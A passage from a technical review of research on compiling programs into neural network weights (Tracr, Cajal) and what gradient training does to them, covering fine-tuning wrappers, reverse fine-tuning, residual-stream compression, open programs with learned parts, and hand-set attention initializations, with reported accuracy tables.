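When the shortcut worked on all the training strings, the networks learned it at every learning rate. They got at least 94% right on test strings where it worked and almost nothing right where it didn't. At a learning rate of 0.01, making 20% of the training strings counterexamples was enough to prevent this, and accuracy was 97%. With 10% counterexamples, accuracy was 39%.

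At the two lowest rates, the networks never properly learned to count b's. This is roughly what the saturation argument predicts, since adding a constant requires changing only a later layer, while counting b's requires selecting different tokens. Attention maps, which show how much each position attends to every other, are consistent with this, as the head still attended to the a's and not the b's at a rate of 0.001.

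However, small steps didn't preserve the old behaviour. After training with a step size of 0.001 and without the shortcut, the network counted a's correctly in only 26% of the test strings, about the same as for b's. The selection of a's was still visible in the attention, but the network no longer turned it into the right answer.

At 0.01 without the shortcut, the head learned to attend to the b's and still attended to the a's. This is surprising if the gap was still near 100, because the loss would then have had almost no direct effect on the head's attention. Training may have changed the attention through weights that several letters share, or through empty layers that the noise had made trainable, but the paper doesn't explain the change.

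### A wrapper around the old count

Jain and colleagues call the added constant a wrapper, a small learned change that alters the output but leaves the underlying capability in place. To test this, they tried to remove the wrapper. For each weight w in the fine-tuned network, they calculated the gradient g of the error on the original task of counting a's. Setting w to zero should reduce that error by roughly w × g, so they deleted the weight with the largest product.

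Deleting that single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points in networks trained with the shortcut at rates of 0.01 and 0.001. The networks still gave a range of answers, so the improvement didn't come from always guessing a common number.

This is good evidence that the compiled counter was still working, and better evidence than the attention maps, because a head can attend to the a's even if later layers don't use the result. In the shortcut networks, the output depended on the old count throughout, and the wrapper only shifted it.

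The paper's probing results come from small transformers that learned to count by training instead of compilation. These models had about 3 million weights and were trained on strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned to count b's. A probe is a simple linear model that predicts some quantity from a network's internal values. In most cases, probes could still recover the number of a's after fine-tuning. They did worse when the researchers used a higher learning rate and the network's earlier training had rarely involved counting b's. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons also restored much of the old ability when the learning rate in fine-tuning was low. So wrappers aren't unique to compiled weights, though they involved more of the network in the trained models.

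### How quickly the old count returned

Another way to look for a hidden capability is to retrain the network on its old task and see how fast it recovers, which Jain and colleagues call reverse fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, the compiled network quickly relearned to count a's, even at a rate of 0.0001. A network that had originally learned to count b's needed a much higher rate to learn to count a's, and it learned more slowly.

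They give clearer figures for the grammar models:

| Starting point | Steps to count a's well |
|---|---|
| Had often practised counting b's before fine-tuning | 100 to 1,000 |
| Had rarely practised counting b's | About 3,000 |
| Comparison network that first learned to count b's | About 4,500, and only at the higher rate |

Fast relearning shows that something useful remained, but not whether the old counter is intact or its leftover pieces make a good starting point for a new one. Deleting one weight is a more convincing test because it involves no retraining.

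Relearning was also fast in somewhat more realistic models. Jain and colleagues trained language models with 91 million weights to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. In one version, the fine-tuning prompts asked for a twist but the stories never had one. Afterwards, 12% of the model's stories contained a twist, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share rose to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up, with 81% to the fine-tuned model's 75%. The early difference matters for safety training that tries to remove a dangerous ability.

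### When training destroys the program

Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1 without the shortcut did destroy the compiled counter. The network counted b's perfectly, but its attention to the a's was badly distorted. Further training at 0.001 didn't restore the old count, though a tenth of that rate had been enough after gentler fine-tuning. But when all the training strings contained the shortcut, the head kept attending to the a's even at 0.1, presumably because the network still needed their count.

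A second task shows that damage can begin at much lower rates. Jain and colleagues compiled a program that finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to find the letter at a different rank. The first block works out the order of the letters, and the last block reads off the one that is wanted. The shortcut this time was a fixed distance in the alphabet between the old answer and the new one. These are the accuracies on test strings where the shortcut fails:

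| Learning rate | Shortcut in no training strings | Shortcut in all training strings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.01 | 52.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.001 | 28.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.0001 | 91.1% | 88.6% |

The lowest rate worked well because it left the sorting step intact and changed only which letter the last block read. The two middle rates damaged the sorting without replacing it with anything as good. A rate of 0.1 also damaged the sorting, but the network still reached 99.3%, so it must have learned another way to do the task.

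The 88.6% is perhaps the most interesting number in the paper for anyone who wants to use compiled components as priors. Every training string was compatible with the shortcut, yet the network mostly learned the intended rule, probably because it already had a sorted list and only needed to read a different place in it. In the counting task, by contrast, the compiled program made only the wrong answer easy to compute. Jain and colleagues didn't compare these networks with scrambled ones, so the results don't prove that the compiled program made the difference. But they suggest that a compiled prior helps if the program contains an intermediate result that the new task needs, and may hurt if it contains one that is only correlated with the answer.

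Whether fine-tuning changes a compiled model's underlying capabilities depends on the learning rate, and a rate that is safe for a model compiled to count can ruin one compiled to sort. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities is therefore too strong for its own compiled models.

Studies of larger models also find more change. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked the circuits that the language model Pythia-1.4B used for five mathematical tasks, and found that fine-tuning added and removed both components and connections. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found substantial changes in the circuits of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during fine-tuning, especially when more of the new data conflicted with the old behaviour. These findings don't rule out wrappers, because a wrapper is a new part of the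 circuit. But they make it risky to assume that a component will keep its role after fine-tuning.

### Squeezing a compiled model into fewer dimensions

Lindner and colleagues trained compiled models for a different purpose, to compress the residual stream. They froze all the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that translates between the original residual stream and a narrower one. Every layer read and wrote through this matrix.

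The training objective gave equal weight to two penalties, one for wrong outputs and one for any difference between each layer's output and that of the same layer in the original model. The second penalty explicitly trained the model to reproduce the original computation. The researchers trained each model for 300,000 steps.

For the fraction program, 6 dimensions were enough to do the task essentially as well as the original 14. At 8 dimensions, the directions for token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own dimensions, although token x and `is_x` overlapped because they carry nearly the same information. The matrix had dropped the directions for a, b and c, since the program never uses them, and the positions shared space with one another. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps whatever varies most, didn't separate useful from useless features in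 this way.

The result for the sorting program was less reassuring. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. Lindner and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the outputs, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed at about 0.8. The difference came from the variable that holds each token's place in the sorted list. The compiled program stores that place as a one-hot vector, but the compressed model seems to store it as a number along a single direction.

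The compressed model kept the outputs and probably the program's general plan, but it represented the place differently. Freezing all the compiled weights didn't prevent this, because training could still change what they read and write. This is a problem for interpretability research because the program no longer describes the model exactly. Lindner and colleagues examined layer outputs but didn't test the new encoding by changing it and observing the effect, so their account of it is only a likely explanation.

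Output tests alone would have missed the change. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) illustrates this with two Tracr programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b" in different ways. One checks the pair with a single joint rule, while the other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and the current one is "b". The two compiled models agreed at all 98 positions in every string of a's and b's from one to four letters long.

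*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that strict interchange intervention training replaced the single matrix in a 2024 collection of 86 programs. Researchers take an internal value from a run on one input, insert it into a run on another, and train the new model so that its output responds to this swap as the original's does. This trains the model to depend on the right intermediate values, whereas Lindner and colleagues' objective trained it only to reproduce them.

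### Few later experiments

Hardly anyone has trained a compiled transformer further since 2023, and Jain and colleagues' small experiments are still the most detailed evidence of what that training does to the program. Most recent work on written weights does not address this question. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, puts arithmetic circuits into pretrained language models without gradient steps. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), a language model writes the weights of other networks, and those networks get no gradient training either. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained model to imitate a compiled one, so the compiled weights never become part of the final model.

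The closest recent work uses Cajal, a language for partly compiled networks introduced in *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025). *Compiling to transformers* extends Cajal to attention. It takes a program that reverses its input when a certain condition is met, compiles it into an attention head, and then trains the transformer by gradient descent. The paper found that the network could learn to use the program.

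## Compiling one part of a network and learning the rest

Tracr's programs are closed, so training can add to them only by changing what the programmer wrote. An open program has free variables, which are names it uses but doesn't define, and trained parts of the network supply their values. *Compiling to linear neurons* introduces Cajal, a language that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Harvard University designed for open programs.

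Their first example uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. If the image shows a 1, the network should return it unchanged, and if it shows any other digit, the network should turn it into a 1. As a program, this is roughly:

```
if is_one(image) then image else make_one(image)
```

The programmer writes the conditional and leaves the functions `is_one` and `make_one` blank, because networks learn to recognise and redraw handwriting much better than people can write code to do it. The compiler turns the conditional into fixed neurons and connects them to two ordinary networks, which learn the missing functions.

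### From a program to a matrix

Cajal compiles to linear neurons, which only multiply their input by a matrix. A function f is linear if f(αy + βz) = αf(y) + βf(z) for any vectors y and z and any numbers α and β. Linearity makes compiling easy, because the outputs for a few basis vectors determine the output for every other vector. The compiler only has to find those outputs and write them as the columns of a matrix.

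True becomes the basis vector (1, 0) and false becomes (0, 1), much like Tracr's one-hot encoding. The weight matrix for "not" has columns (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are its outputs for true and false. A single number per boolean wouldn't be enough. If true were 2 and false were 5, a function that always returns true would have to multiply 2 by 1 and 5 by 0.4, which a single weight can't do.

Some ordinary programs aren't linear, and Cajal excludes them by requiring a program to use each variable exactly once. Take the function `if x then false else x`, which always returns false but uses x twice. Cajal's conditional multiplies the first branch by the first entry of the condition and the second branch by the second entry, then adds the results. For an input (a, b), this would give

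a × (0, 1) + b × (a, b) = (ab, a + b²)

Doubling the input quadruples ab, so no matrix can compute this. The function `if x then false else false` also always returns false, but it uses x only once and gives (0, a + b), which is linear. The two functions agree when x is exactly true or exactly false, but at (0.9, 0.1) the first gives (0.09, 0.91) and the second gives (0, 1).

A program can't ignore a variable either. Doubling the input of a linear function must double its output, but a function that always returned (0, 1) would give the same output. Conditionals are an exception, in that a variable may appear once in each branch, because an ordinary run of the program uses only one branch.

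The drawback of this approach is that the matrices grow quickly. A function from booleans to booleans needs a 2 × 2 matrix, which has four entries. A function that takes such a function and returns another one needs a 4 × 4 matrix, which has 16. The sizes keep multiplying as a program's functions take and return more complicated functions.

### The conditional as a weighted sum

Suppose `is_one` outputs (0.9, 0.1) for some image, so the network is fairly sure that it shows a 1. Take one pixel whose brightness is 0.2 in the original image and 0.8 in the image that `make_one` has drawn. The conditional returns

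0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

If the condition were exactly (1, 0), the result would be 0.2, as in an ordinary program.

A conventional conditional would pick one branch and discard the other. A small change in the condition would almost never change the output, so the gradient would be zero and `is_one` could not learn from errors in the final image. With the weighted sum, the output changes by 0.2 for each unit of the first entry and by 0.8 for each unit of the second. If the correct brightness is 0.2, gradient descent can adjust `is_one` to make the second entry smaller.

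The branches also receive gradients in proportion to their weights. Here `make_one` gets only a tenth of the gradient it would get if the network were sure the image was not a 1. A branch that the condition rarely selects therefore learns slowly.

### What the correctness theorem covers

The researchers proved that a compiled closed program gives the right boolean, meaning that its neurons output exactly (1, 0) if and only if the program evaluates to true. They also proved a version for open programs, but it applies only when the values of the free variables are vectors that the compiler produced, such as (1, 0) or (0, 1).

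A trained network can output any vector, such as the researchers' example of (1.3, 4.7), which is neither true nor false nor a mixture of the two. With the pixel above, the conditional would return 1.3 × 0.2 + 4.7 × 0.8 = 4.02, far outside the normal range of brightness. The theorem doesn't even cover (0.9, 0.1). Linearity still determines what the compiled neurons do with such vectors, but the result may not make sense as a step of the program.

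The theorem also can't guarantee that training will give the blanks the meanings the programmer intended. The researchers conclude that the practical test of such a compiler is whether the finished network learns its task. They had to find this out by experiment because nobody can predict exactly how a nonlinear network will learn.

### Copying a 1 or drawing one

For the digit task, the compiled network sends the image along three paths. One path, with 100 hidden units, learns to detect whether the image shows a 1. Another, with 300 hidden units, learns to generate an image of a 1. The third is fixed and copies the input image. The conditional then mixes the copy with the generated image. The comparison network has 400 hidden units and no compiled parts.

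*Compiling to linear neurons* reports 627,200 trainable weights for both networks. That is correct for the ordinary network, which has 784 input and 784 output pixels (784 × 400 × 2). But the layer sizes listed for the compiled network imply 549,000 weights, so it probably had about an eighth fewer. If so, the comparison slightly disadvantages the compiled network.

The researchers trained both on 60,000 images and tested them on another 10,000. They tried four learning rates and four batch sizes (the number of images used for each update), with five random seeds for each combination. Every run went through the training images ten times.

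The ordinary network quickly learned to draw the same 1 whatever the input, and it never improved further. The compiled network also drew a standard 1 for other digits, but it learned to return real 1s almost unchanged. The researchers measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score that rises by ten points when the squared error falls to a tenth. An output that is always the same 1 scores about 20, and a nearly perfect copy scores between 30 and 40. The best compiled networks beat the best ordinary ones at every batch size.

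In a typical run, the compiled network overused the copying path for the first 100 updates, applying it to every digit. By update 150, it had stopped using that path, even for 1s. It then gradually returned to using the path for images of 1s over the rest of the 3,000 updates the researchers tracked.

The weighted sum may explain this. At the start, the drawing path produces noise, so copying the input works better. Once that path can draw an average 1, it is right for about nine images in ten and not far off for the rest. The only remaining reason to copy is the small difference between each real 1 and the average 1, which gives a weak gradient.

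The copying path was frozen, so its weights and function had not changed by update 150, but the output no longer depended on it. Someone who tested the network at that point would have concluded that the written part was useless.

The known structure also helped the researchers fix a mistake. The trained network failed to copy one image of a 1 that looked rather like a 2. The output of the `is_one` path showed that the network had classified the image as some other digit. When the researchers overwrote this output with the value typical of a 1, the network returned the original image, which showed that it used the conditional as written, at least on this image. They then corrected the error by adding a penalty for wrong answers on the `is_one` path during training.

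The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the conditional, though. Returning an exact copy is the hardest part of the task, and the compiled network had a perfect copier built in. An ordinary network has to compress 784 pixels into 400 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Many standard networks avoid this with a skip connection, which adds the input to the output, and a comparison with one of those would have been fairer. The researchers expect that some ordinary network could solve the task.

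### The same wiring with random contents

A second task in the same paper allows a better test. The network sees two digits and has to answer yes if both are even or both are odd, and no otherwise. The written part is:

```
if x then (if y then yes else no) else (if y then no else yes)
```

Two separate networks supply x and y, one for each image. They are trained only on whether the final answer is right, with no labels for whether a digit is even.

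If x is (a₁, a₂) and y is (b₁, b₂), the compiled program multiplies each entry of x by each entry of y and combines the four products with fixed weights:

| | a₁b₁ | a₁b₂ | a₂b₁ | a₂b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both networks output (0.9, 0.1), the score for yes is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the score for no is 0.18.

The control keeps everything except the contents of this table. It has the same two networks and the same four products, but the eight numbers start out random and change during training. If it does as well as the true program, the program's logic isn't what helps. The researchers trained on 30,000 pairs of images and tested on 5,000, again with 16 combinations of settings and five seeds each:

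| Network | Trainable weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network that sees both images | 628,000 | Lowest |
| Compiled wiring, random contents | 628,808 | In between, slightly below the true program |
| True program | 628,800 | Highest |
| True program, with booleans encoded as functions | 633,600 | About equal to the true program |

So most of the benefit came from the wiring. The ordinary network has to learn the answer for 100 combinations of digits, and 30,000 training pairs give it about 300 examples of each. The other networks process each image separately, so each has only ten digits to tell apart and gets about 3,000 examples of each. They still process the images separately when the table is random.

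The table is also easy to learn because it has only eight numbers. A small gap is expected when the missing program is this short, and it doesn't show how much a longer program would add. For example, the feed-forward layer that ALTA compiled for SCAN contained far more than a network could plausibly learn in a few updates.

This result is almost the opposite of what Towell and Shavlik found for DNA, where networks wired according to the written rules but given random weights did no better than ordinary networks. Their wiring only determined which units were connected, while Cajal's also multiplies the outputs of different networks, an operation that an ordinary layer of ReLU units can only approximate.

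Even the true program does not determine what its inputs mean. If both networks learned to output "true" for odd digits instead of even ones, every final answer would be the same. A researcher who assumed that x meant "even" because the programmer intended it could therefore be wrong, even if the network's final answers were all correct.

### Repeating a learned step

*Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2026) adds loops to Cajal. In its main task, the network has to blur an image vertically as many times as the digit it shows, so a 3 gets blurred three times and a 0 stays the same. The program contains the loop, one trained network sets how many times it repeats, and another learns to perform a single blur.

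A whole number can't change by a small amount, so "repeat n times" has no useful gradient with respect to n. Cajal solves this in the same way as for conditionals. It represents 2 as (0, 0, 1, 0, …), with one entry for each possible number, and returns a weighted sum of all the possible results. If the network is 90% sure that a digit is a 2 and gives the other 10% to 3, the output is

0.9 × B²x + 0.1 × B³x

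where x is the image and B is the matrix for one blur. The researchers allowed for up to ten steps and proved that closed programs with loops also compile correctly.

The theorem places no limit on the size of B, so the compiled network's outputs sometimes exploded during training, before it had learned a reasonable blur. For example, if an early version of the blur doubles the brightness, nine repetitions multiply it by 2⁹ = 512. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues suggest that a compiler could prevent this by limiting the size of the vectors that trained parts can supply.

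Each network was trained with three learning rates, three batch sizes and ten seeds. The ordinary comparison network, which had three convolutional layers (a standard design for images), learned to apply much the same blur to every digit. The compiled network learned to blur the right number of times, and the version with random contents did about equally well. The compiled network first learned to reproduce the original image and then to blur it, while the random version slowly learned the blurring without first learning to reproduce the image.

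This time the random version differed substantially from the program. It multiplied every pixel by every entry of the digit vector and applied a random matrix to the products. That matrix has 784 × 7,840 entries, or more than six million, because there are 784 pixels and ten possible numbers. The matrix must have changed during training, since nothing else in the network could have learned to blur.

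A matrix that large amounts to a separate image filter for each digit. Blurring an image n times is a linear operation, so the filter for digit n can encode all n blurs at once, without repeating a step. The random version could therefore represent a complete solution, and it had plenty of examples of every digit to learn from. It kept the program's inputs and outputs but lost its main idea of applying the same blur n times.

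Leaving some cases out of training would test that idea. The training data could include blurred images only for digits up to 4, with a ready-made digit recogniser so that the network could still identify a 7. The compiled loop should then blur a 7 seven times, because the network would already have learned how to apply one blur. The random version would have had no examples from which to learn its filter for 7. Both papers instead tested new images of digits that were well covered in training, so their results give little evidence about whether a compiled program works as a prior.

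In another experiment, the network had to return even digits unchanged and blur odd ones. This time the true program had the best scores. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues explain that its written branch for even digits copies the image exactly, so the network got the whole image right whenever it recognised an even digit. It blurred odd digits about as well as before. The written program's clearest advantage was perfect copying, as in the first paper's digit task.

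The first paper concluded that networks learn better when the compiler preserves more of the program's behaviour. The loop experiment doesn't fit this very well, since keeping only the types and discarding the behaviour made little difference to the final result. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their experiments as tests of the theory, not engineering benchmarks.

### A library of programs inside a language model

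Ten repetitions are very few for an ordinary program. An earlier project had tried to give a language model much longer programs. *Augmenting Language Models with Composable Differentiable Libraries* (2024), apparently an anonymous version of the paper on neurally compiled libraries, attached a differentiable computer to Llama 3.2, Meta's openly released model. The computer was the register machine that Bunel and colleagues had used for their compiled programs, with an added instruction for calling library functions.

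The language model reads a request such as "Add 3 and 4" and runs all but its last layer. The resulting vector determines which library function to call and what inputs to give it. The computer runs every function and weights each result by how strongly the model selected that function, which is the same method Cajal's conditional uses. The last layer turns the result into an answer. Training updated all the language model's weights but left the compiled programs frozen. It used only the correct answers, so the model had to learn what to send to the computer without being shown.

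This worked well for arithmetic. With 128 possible numbers, the billion-parameter version of Llama learned to use a calculator, compiled as a lookup table, perfectly within nine passes through the training data. A tiny transformer trained from scratch also reached 100%, after 132 passes. The researchers also tried circuits built from soft logic gates, in which "and" is a × b and "not" is 1 − a. These can handle numbers of any size, but they were harder to learn with because the gradient has to pass through many gates. The researchers suggested training a model with the table, then replacing the table with a circuit or a real calculator that takes the same inputs.

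To see how depth affects training, they gave a very small network a compiled program that adds numbers recursively, as in the Fibonacci sequence. Each level of recursion took eight steps of the computer:

| Levels | Steps | Accuracy with 128 numbers | Accuracy with 256 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 85.8% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 24 | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 32 | 46.4% | 89.4% |
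| 5 | 40 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 6 | 48 | 100% | 100% |

The paper's conclusion mentions an initial threshold for trainable depth, but these results show no such threshold, since the deepest program was the easiest to learn with. The drop at four levels was much smaller with 256 numbers, which also meant more training data, so the researchers attributed it to a statistical trap in the task.

Sorting was the only task on which a deep program clearly did worse than hoped. The compiled program had 42 instructions and often needed hundreds of steps. The billion-parameter model's accuracy was 36.5% on strings of 8 characters, 35.0% on 10 and 33.4% on 12. If training breaks down beyond some depth, the limit may be between 48 steps and several hundred, but sorting is poor evidence for this. Llama reads text in tokens that can contain several letters, so it first had to learn to split each string into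 characters, with no direct feedback on the splitting. The researchers thought this was the main difficulty. The scores give that explanation some support, because accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 12 characters, even though the sorting method typically needs more than twice as many steps for 12.

A correct, frozen program inside a model is of little use unless the model learns to give it the right inputs. Cajal's image tasks avoided most of this problem because handwritten digits are easy to recognise. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment that wrote rules for logical reasoning into the weights of the language model BERT. Those weights were not frozen, and gradient descent immediately moved them away from the rules.

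### An open program in an attention head

*Compiling to transformers* applies Cajal to transformers, the architecture Tracr was built for, and proves the compiler correct there too. Its conditional reverse program specifies only part of what the transformer does. The researchers wanted models that learn by gradient descent but still contain a known mechanism, which would give interpretability methods a partial ground truth.

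Reversing a sequence on a condition fits naturally into attention. With three tokens, keeping the order means that each position attends to itself, and reversing it means that the first position attends to the third and the third to the first. If the condition is (0.9, 0.1) and true means "reverse", a weighted sum of the two patterns gives:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
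| First position | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second position | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third position | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

A head built like this would avoid the worst problem with training Tracr's attention. Its two patterns are fixed, so the model only has to learn when to use each one. The gradient for that choice doesn't pass through attention scores that are 100 apart.

*Compiling to transformers* found that transformers can learn to use the compiled program. This is more interesting than the same finding would be for the image networks, whose outputs all had to pass through the conditional. A transformer can bypass the compiled head, because the residual stream carries every token past it and other heads can learn to reverse the sequence. To check whether a trained network does this, a researcher could switch the condition from true to false inside the network without changing the input. If the network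 relies on the compiled head, the order of the output should flip.

Researchers can also prevent the bypass during training. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does this with attention heads in a model the size of GPT-2. The researchers first trained the model normally. They then removed its layer normalization, replaced selected attention heads with written programs, and adjusted some of the remaining weights to fit. They adjusted only weights whose contribution disappears when the program is removed.

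If the output in the earlier frozen-counter example is y = u·c + r, where c is the compiled count, then removing the count removes u·c but leaves r. This rule lets training adjust u but not r, so the rest of the network can't learn to replace the counter. Training could still set u to zero, but the output would then lose the count with nothing to replace it.

With the bypass closed, the researchers could exhaustively check one small circuit, which has three connections and closes a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. They verified that its decisions matched the written program's on all 1,280 prompts in a set they had specified in advance. The guarantee covers only that circuit and those prompts, and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* does not claim to verify a whole language model.

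## Setting attention patterns by hand before training

Compiling a program into an attention head fixes both which positions the head attends to and how it uses the information there. Developers can instead set only the heads' initial attention patterns and leave the rest to training. This takes much less knowledge than writing a program. Researchers have mostly tried it on image recognition, where a useful prior is that neighbouring parts of a picture usually belong together.

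A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. If its weights start out random, it has to learn from the data that neighbouring patches matter. Convolutional networks have this built in, because each unit takes input from only a small area, and they usually do better than vision transformers on small datasets.

### Imitating trained networks

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, examined vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. In many heads, the product of the query and key matrices had clearly positive numbers along its diagonal. They therefore started new networks with

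W_Q W_Kᵀ ≈ 0.7Z + 0.7I

where Z is random noise and I is the identity matrix. If the product were exactly I, the score between two patches would be the dot product of their own vectors, and each patch would attend mostly to itself and to patches with similar vectors. Each vector includes a position code built from sine waves, and neighbouring patches have similar codes, so the heads start out looking nearby.

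The network stores W_Q and W_K separately, so Trockman and Kolter had to split the product into two matrices. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ has non-negative numbers (the singular values) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They kept the k largest singular values and the matching columns of U and V, where k is the number of entries in a key, and set W_Q = UΣ^½ and W_K = VΣ^½. In their standard small model, k is 64 and the full product is 192 × 192, so the two matrices can only approximate it.

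They also gave the product of the value and output matrices a negative diagonal, as in the trained networks, so each head subtracts part of the input it attends to. The method therefore sets a little of what the heads compute as well as where they attend.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 90.8%. On ImageNet, the gain was 4.1 percentage points with a short training recipe designed for convolutional networks and about half a point with a longer one designed for transformers. For a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) fell only from 28.9 to 28.2.

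Copying the attention weights and position codes from an ImageNet-trained network gave 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the formula gave 91.4% in the same comparison. So for this purpose, the simple diagonal pattern captured just about everything useful in the trained attention weights. After training on CIFAR-10, attention in the early layers still looked like that of the ImageNet-trained network, but the later layers looked more like those of a network trained from a random start.

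Trockman and Kolter speculated that people might use their knowledge of a subject to "program" models before training. Their method is a very weak version of this, since it builds in little more than a preference for attending to nearby positions.

### Starting attention as a convolution

*Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (Zheng, Li and Lucey, 2024) uses a more definite pattern. Each head starts by attending to exactly one patch at a fixed offset, such as one step up and one step left, so each row of the head's attention table has a single 1.

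A convolution takes a weighted sum over a small block of patches, often 3 × 3. Nine attention heads, one for each position in the block, would supply all the terms of that sum, and training could find the weights. Zheng and colleagues first tested this idea in a convolutional network, which reached 90.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fixed filters that each selected one position, compared with 91.8% with trained filters.

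The softmax makes it hard to calculate query and key matrices for this pattern, and singular value decomposition left large errors. Zheng and colleagues instead fitted the matrices by gradient descent before the real training began. They fed in only the position codes, without any images, compared the resulting attention with the target, and adjusted W_Q and W_K for 10,000 steps. This takes about five seconds.

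They compared the methods in a small vision transformer with three heads per layer:

| Dataset | Random start | Mimetic | One patch per head, 3 × 3 block | One patch per head, 5 × 5 block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 91.2% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5% | 70.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.2% | 97.5% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet | 73.4% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 74.4% |

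The exact pattern did no better overall than the vague one here. Three heads can cover only three of the nine places in a block. A larger model with six heads did benefit from the exact pattern on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 66.8% from a random start, 73.9% with mimetic initialization and 76.0% with the 3 × 3 pattern. Zheng and colleagues also warn that fitting a pattern through the softmax can leave the weights where gradients are very small, a problem that is much worse with Tracr's sharp attention.

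### Better starting weights without a pattern

These gains don't prove that the pattern itself helped, because special starting weights can also make a network easier to train. A method designed only for easier training, with no built-in attention to neighbouring patches, does about as well. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2026) starts the query and key matrices as random matrices with perpendicular columns of length 1, and the value matrices as identity matrices.

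The aim is a low condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. If the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its weights has a high condition number, gradient descent makes fast progress in some directions and slow progress in others. Saratchandran and Lucey derive an upper bound on this number that shrinks when the query, key and value matrices have condition number 1, the lowest possible. The theory is only a rough guide because the bound, taken literally, is infinite. Adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the softmax unchanged, so one matrix in the bound always has a singular value of zero. The condition number still stayed lower during training in their measurements.

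| Model and task | Random start | Mimetic | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| Small vision transformer, photographs of pets | 26.7% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Larger vision transformer, ImageNet | 80.3% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 with 472 million weights, Wikipedia articles (perplexity) | 44.2 | 43.8 | 42.7 |

On pets, mimetic initialization raised accuracy by 21 points, but conditioned initialization gave the same improvement without building in a preference for nearby patches. Higher accuracy on new images similar to the training images is therefore weaker evidence of a prior than results on cases that the training data do not settle.

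### The same pattern in two places

Ma and colleagues tested such cases in *Making Transformers Logical*. Their simplest task, two-bit parity, uses inputs of 1 and −1, and the answer is the product of the first two. Training leaves out every input in which both are −1. The networks can fit the rest with a simpler rule that only adds:

| First input | Second input | Correct answer (product) | Simpler rule (sum minus 1) | In training? |
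|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | No |

This is the same kind of gap that the string `)(` reveals in the bracket example. Transformers tend to learn the simpler rule, and Ma and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing which inputs could attend to which.

They put the same attention pattern in two different places. In one version, they fitted the query and key matrices to it, using either singular value decomposition or gradient descent. In the other, they added a table of trainable numbers, called a mask, directly to the attention scores:

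softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log σ(M))

Here σ is the logistic function. The entries of M start at 20 for pairs of tokens that should interact and −20 for pairs that shouldn't. Since log σ(20) is almost 0 and log σ(−20) is almost −20, the mask lowers the attention scores of unwanted pairs by about 20 relative to wanted ones. Nothing is frozen, so during training the mask can change, and the model can also learn query and key weights that counteract it.

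The researchers ran each version with five random seeds. This is the accuracy on the kinds of input left out of training:

| Task | Random start | Query-key, decomposition | Query-key, gradient descent | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Sum of products of three neighbours in a circle | 4% | 59% | 0% | 99% |
| Majority of three inputs | 60% | 64% | 70% | 100% |

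For the majority task, the simpler rule gives the right sign in half of the unseen cases, so 60% is only slightly better. On a fourth task, which combines three products with different weights, the mask reduced the error on unseen cases from 15.0 to 5.4 but didn't solve the task.

Models with a random mask and models with a mask of zeros both scored 0% on parity, so adding trainable parameters wasn't enough. Ma and colleagues don't report a more demanding control, which would use a mask as strong as the hand-set one but with its entries in the wrong places.

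The mask also helped when training examples were scarce. The researchers trained networks to multiply three-digit numbers using 3% of the million possible pairs. Networks with the mask got 78% of the remaining answers completely right, compared with 7% for those with a random start and about 10% for the query-key versions. For addition, with 0.4% of the pairs, networks with the mask got 60% right and none of the others got more than about 2%.

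### Why the mask lasted

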